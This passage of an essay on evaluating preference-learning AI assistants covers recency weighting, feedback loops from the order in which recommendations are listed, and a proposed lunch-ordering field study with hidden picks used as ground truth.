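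Users' choices also often depend on circumstances outside their interactions with the assistant. Benchmarks of context-dependent preferences include the relevant circumstances in the conversation, but a traveller who suddenly starts avoiding connecting flights because of a new baby may never mention the baby.

Preferences also drift, so old evidence should count for less. One simple method multiplies the weight of each booking by a factor $\gamma$ every time the user takes another trip. The total weight of a long history is then

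$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

An hour-long experiment does not test the tradeoff between having enough evidence about a user and having recent evidence. If an assistant multiplies the weight of past evidence by $\gamma$ after each trip, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ it never has more than ten trips' worth of evidence, however long it has served the user. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it adapts quickly but has at most two trips' worth. For someone who flies four times a year, ten trips take two and a half years, so an assistant that keeps more evidence also relies on older trips that may no longer reflect the user's preferences.

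The assistant's suggestions are another problem because they influence the choices it learns from. Suppose a traveller has no preference between JetBlue and Delta, but takes whichever the assistant lists first 70% of the time. The assistant starts by listing JetBlue first, and the traveller takes it on seven of the first ten trips. The assistant initially gives equal probability to the traveller being a JetBlue fan who takes JetBlue 70% of the time, a Delta fan who takes it 30% of the time, or someone indifferent who takes it half the time. If it doesn't account for the effect of list order, it now puts the probability of a JetBlue fan at 68%. After 14 JetBlue flights in 20 trips, that probability rises to 84%, so the assistant keeps listing JetBlue first.

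In this example, only the assistant's record is wrong, and the assistant could discover the mistake by sometimes listing Delta first. A change in the user's taste is harder to detect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how people choose content that fits their interests, and how that content may then change their interests and their next choices. It adds that this cycle does not always escalate, and that a user's next request to an AI assistant may likewise reflect the assistant's earlier replies. Shuffling the list would show what the user likes now, but finding out whether the assistant caused the change would require a comparison with similar users who received no suggestions.

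Delegating choices to an assistant can narrow the record of what a user chooses, even if the user's tastes stay the same. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), AI agents with a profile of a Facebook user chose between pairs of pages, both of which matched preferences the user had already expressed. Personalised agents chose a narrower range of topics, by about 0.31 standard deviations. An assistant that treated its own choices as new evidence about the user could narrow them further each round, though the experiment did not test repeated rounds.

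### When an artificial experiment is enough

The defence of artificial experiments is that they can isolate a mechanism by varying one factor and holding the others constant. In everyday use, an assistant's accuracy depends on its learning method, the user's mood, the season and the flights on sale, all at once. The assistant itself may also change because companies update their models, and *HARP* (2026) lists this among the difficulties of studying commercial systems.

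A laboratory finding should hold in everyday use if its mechanism doesn't depend on what the experiment left out. Qiu and colleagues' flight task is a useful test because they ran it with both simulated users and people. The advantage of Bayesian over oracle teaching, which concerns how a model learns from choices, held with both. In some model families, the large advantage over untrained models did not hold with people, because it had depended on the simulated users' random preferences.

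Showing that a method can work requires less realism than measuring how well it works. AssistanceZero established that an assistant can infer a building plan from a person's actions, and one artificial house is enough to establish this. FLIGHTPREF's 59.1% accuracy, by contrast, depends on its eight features, its random weights and its selected players. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as information about one specific configuration. Researchers who suspect that an experiment left out an important feature of everyday use can add it, for instance by giving errors more serious consequences, and check whether the better method keeps its advantage.

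### A study with real preferences and a right answer

In experiments so far, researchers have mostly had to choose between invented preferences, which they can check, and real ones, which they can't. A study of lunch orders would let them check real preferences. Suppose 120 office workers who already order lunch through an app do so twice a week for twelve weeks, making 2,880 orders in all. They spend their own money, and the researchers take $3 off each order, which costs them $8,640. The researchers use the same version of the assistant throughout.

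The assistant recommends a meal for most orders. For a random quarter of orders, it records its pick privately, and the app shows the menu in shuffled order with no recommendation. The meal the person then orders counts as the right answer. This gives 720 scored orders, and several assistants can make hidden picks for each one. One of them should pick using only the meals' popularity, since much of the accuracy in earlier experiments came from general tastes. If exactly one of two assistants is right on 30% of the scored orders, the study can measure the difference in their accuracy to within about four percentage points. The margin is slightly wider in practice because each person orders repeatedly.

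When someone's order differs from the assistant's pick, the difference may not matter much to them, or they may have chosen badly. To check, the app could reveal the pick after the order and offer a random sum between nothing and $4 to switch. If most people switch for 50 cents, the assistant's errors usually cost them no more than that. If they switch for nothing, its pick was probably at least as good. A yes-or-no offer is better than asking people to name a price, because the prices people named in Slovic's experiments often contradicted their choices.

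To measure feedback, the researchers could withhold recommendations from half the participants throughout. For the other half, they could pick one of two equally suitable restaurants at random and have the assistant promote it during the first month. If these participants still order from it more often in the third month, on days without a recommendation, the early suggestions shaped their later choices. They might have come to like the food because they chose it, or discovered that it was good.

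The design also responds to the psychologist Egon Brunswik's complaint that researchers sample participants to represent a population but pick the situations by hand, which *Keep it real* describes as a double standard. Here the participants decide when they eat and with whom, so the orders cover rushed days, team lunches and the week someone gives up meat.

The study used lunch orders, where a bad choice costs about $12, so it could not show how carefully people teach an assistant whose mistakes might cost them $200. Flight bookings would test that, but someone who flies four times a year would provide only one scored booking a year.
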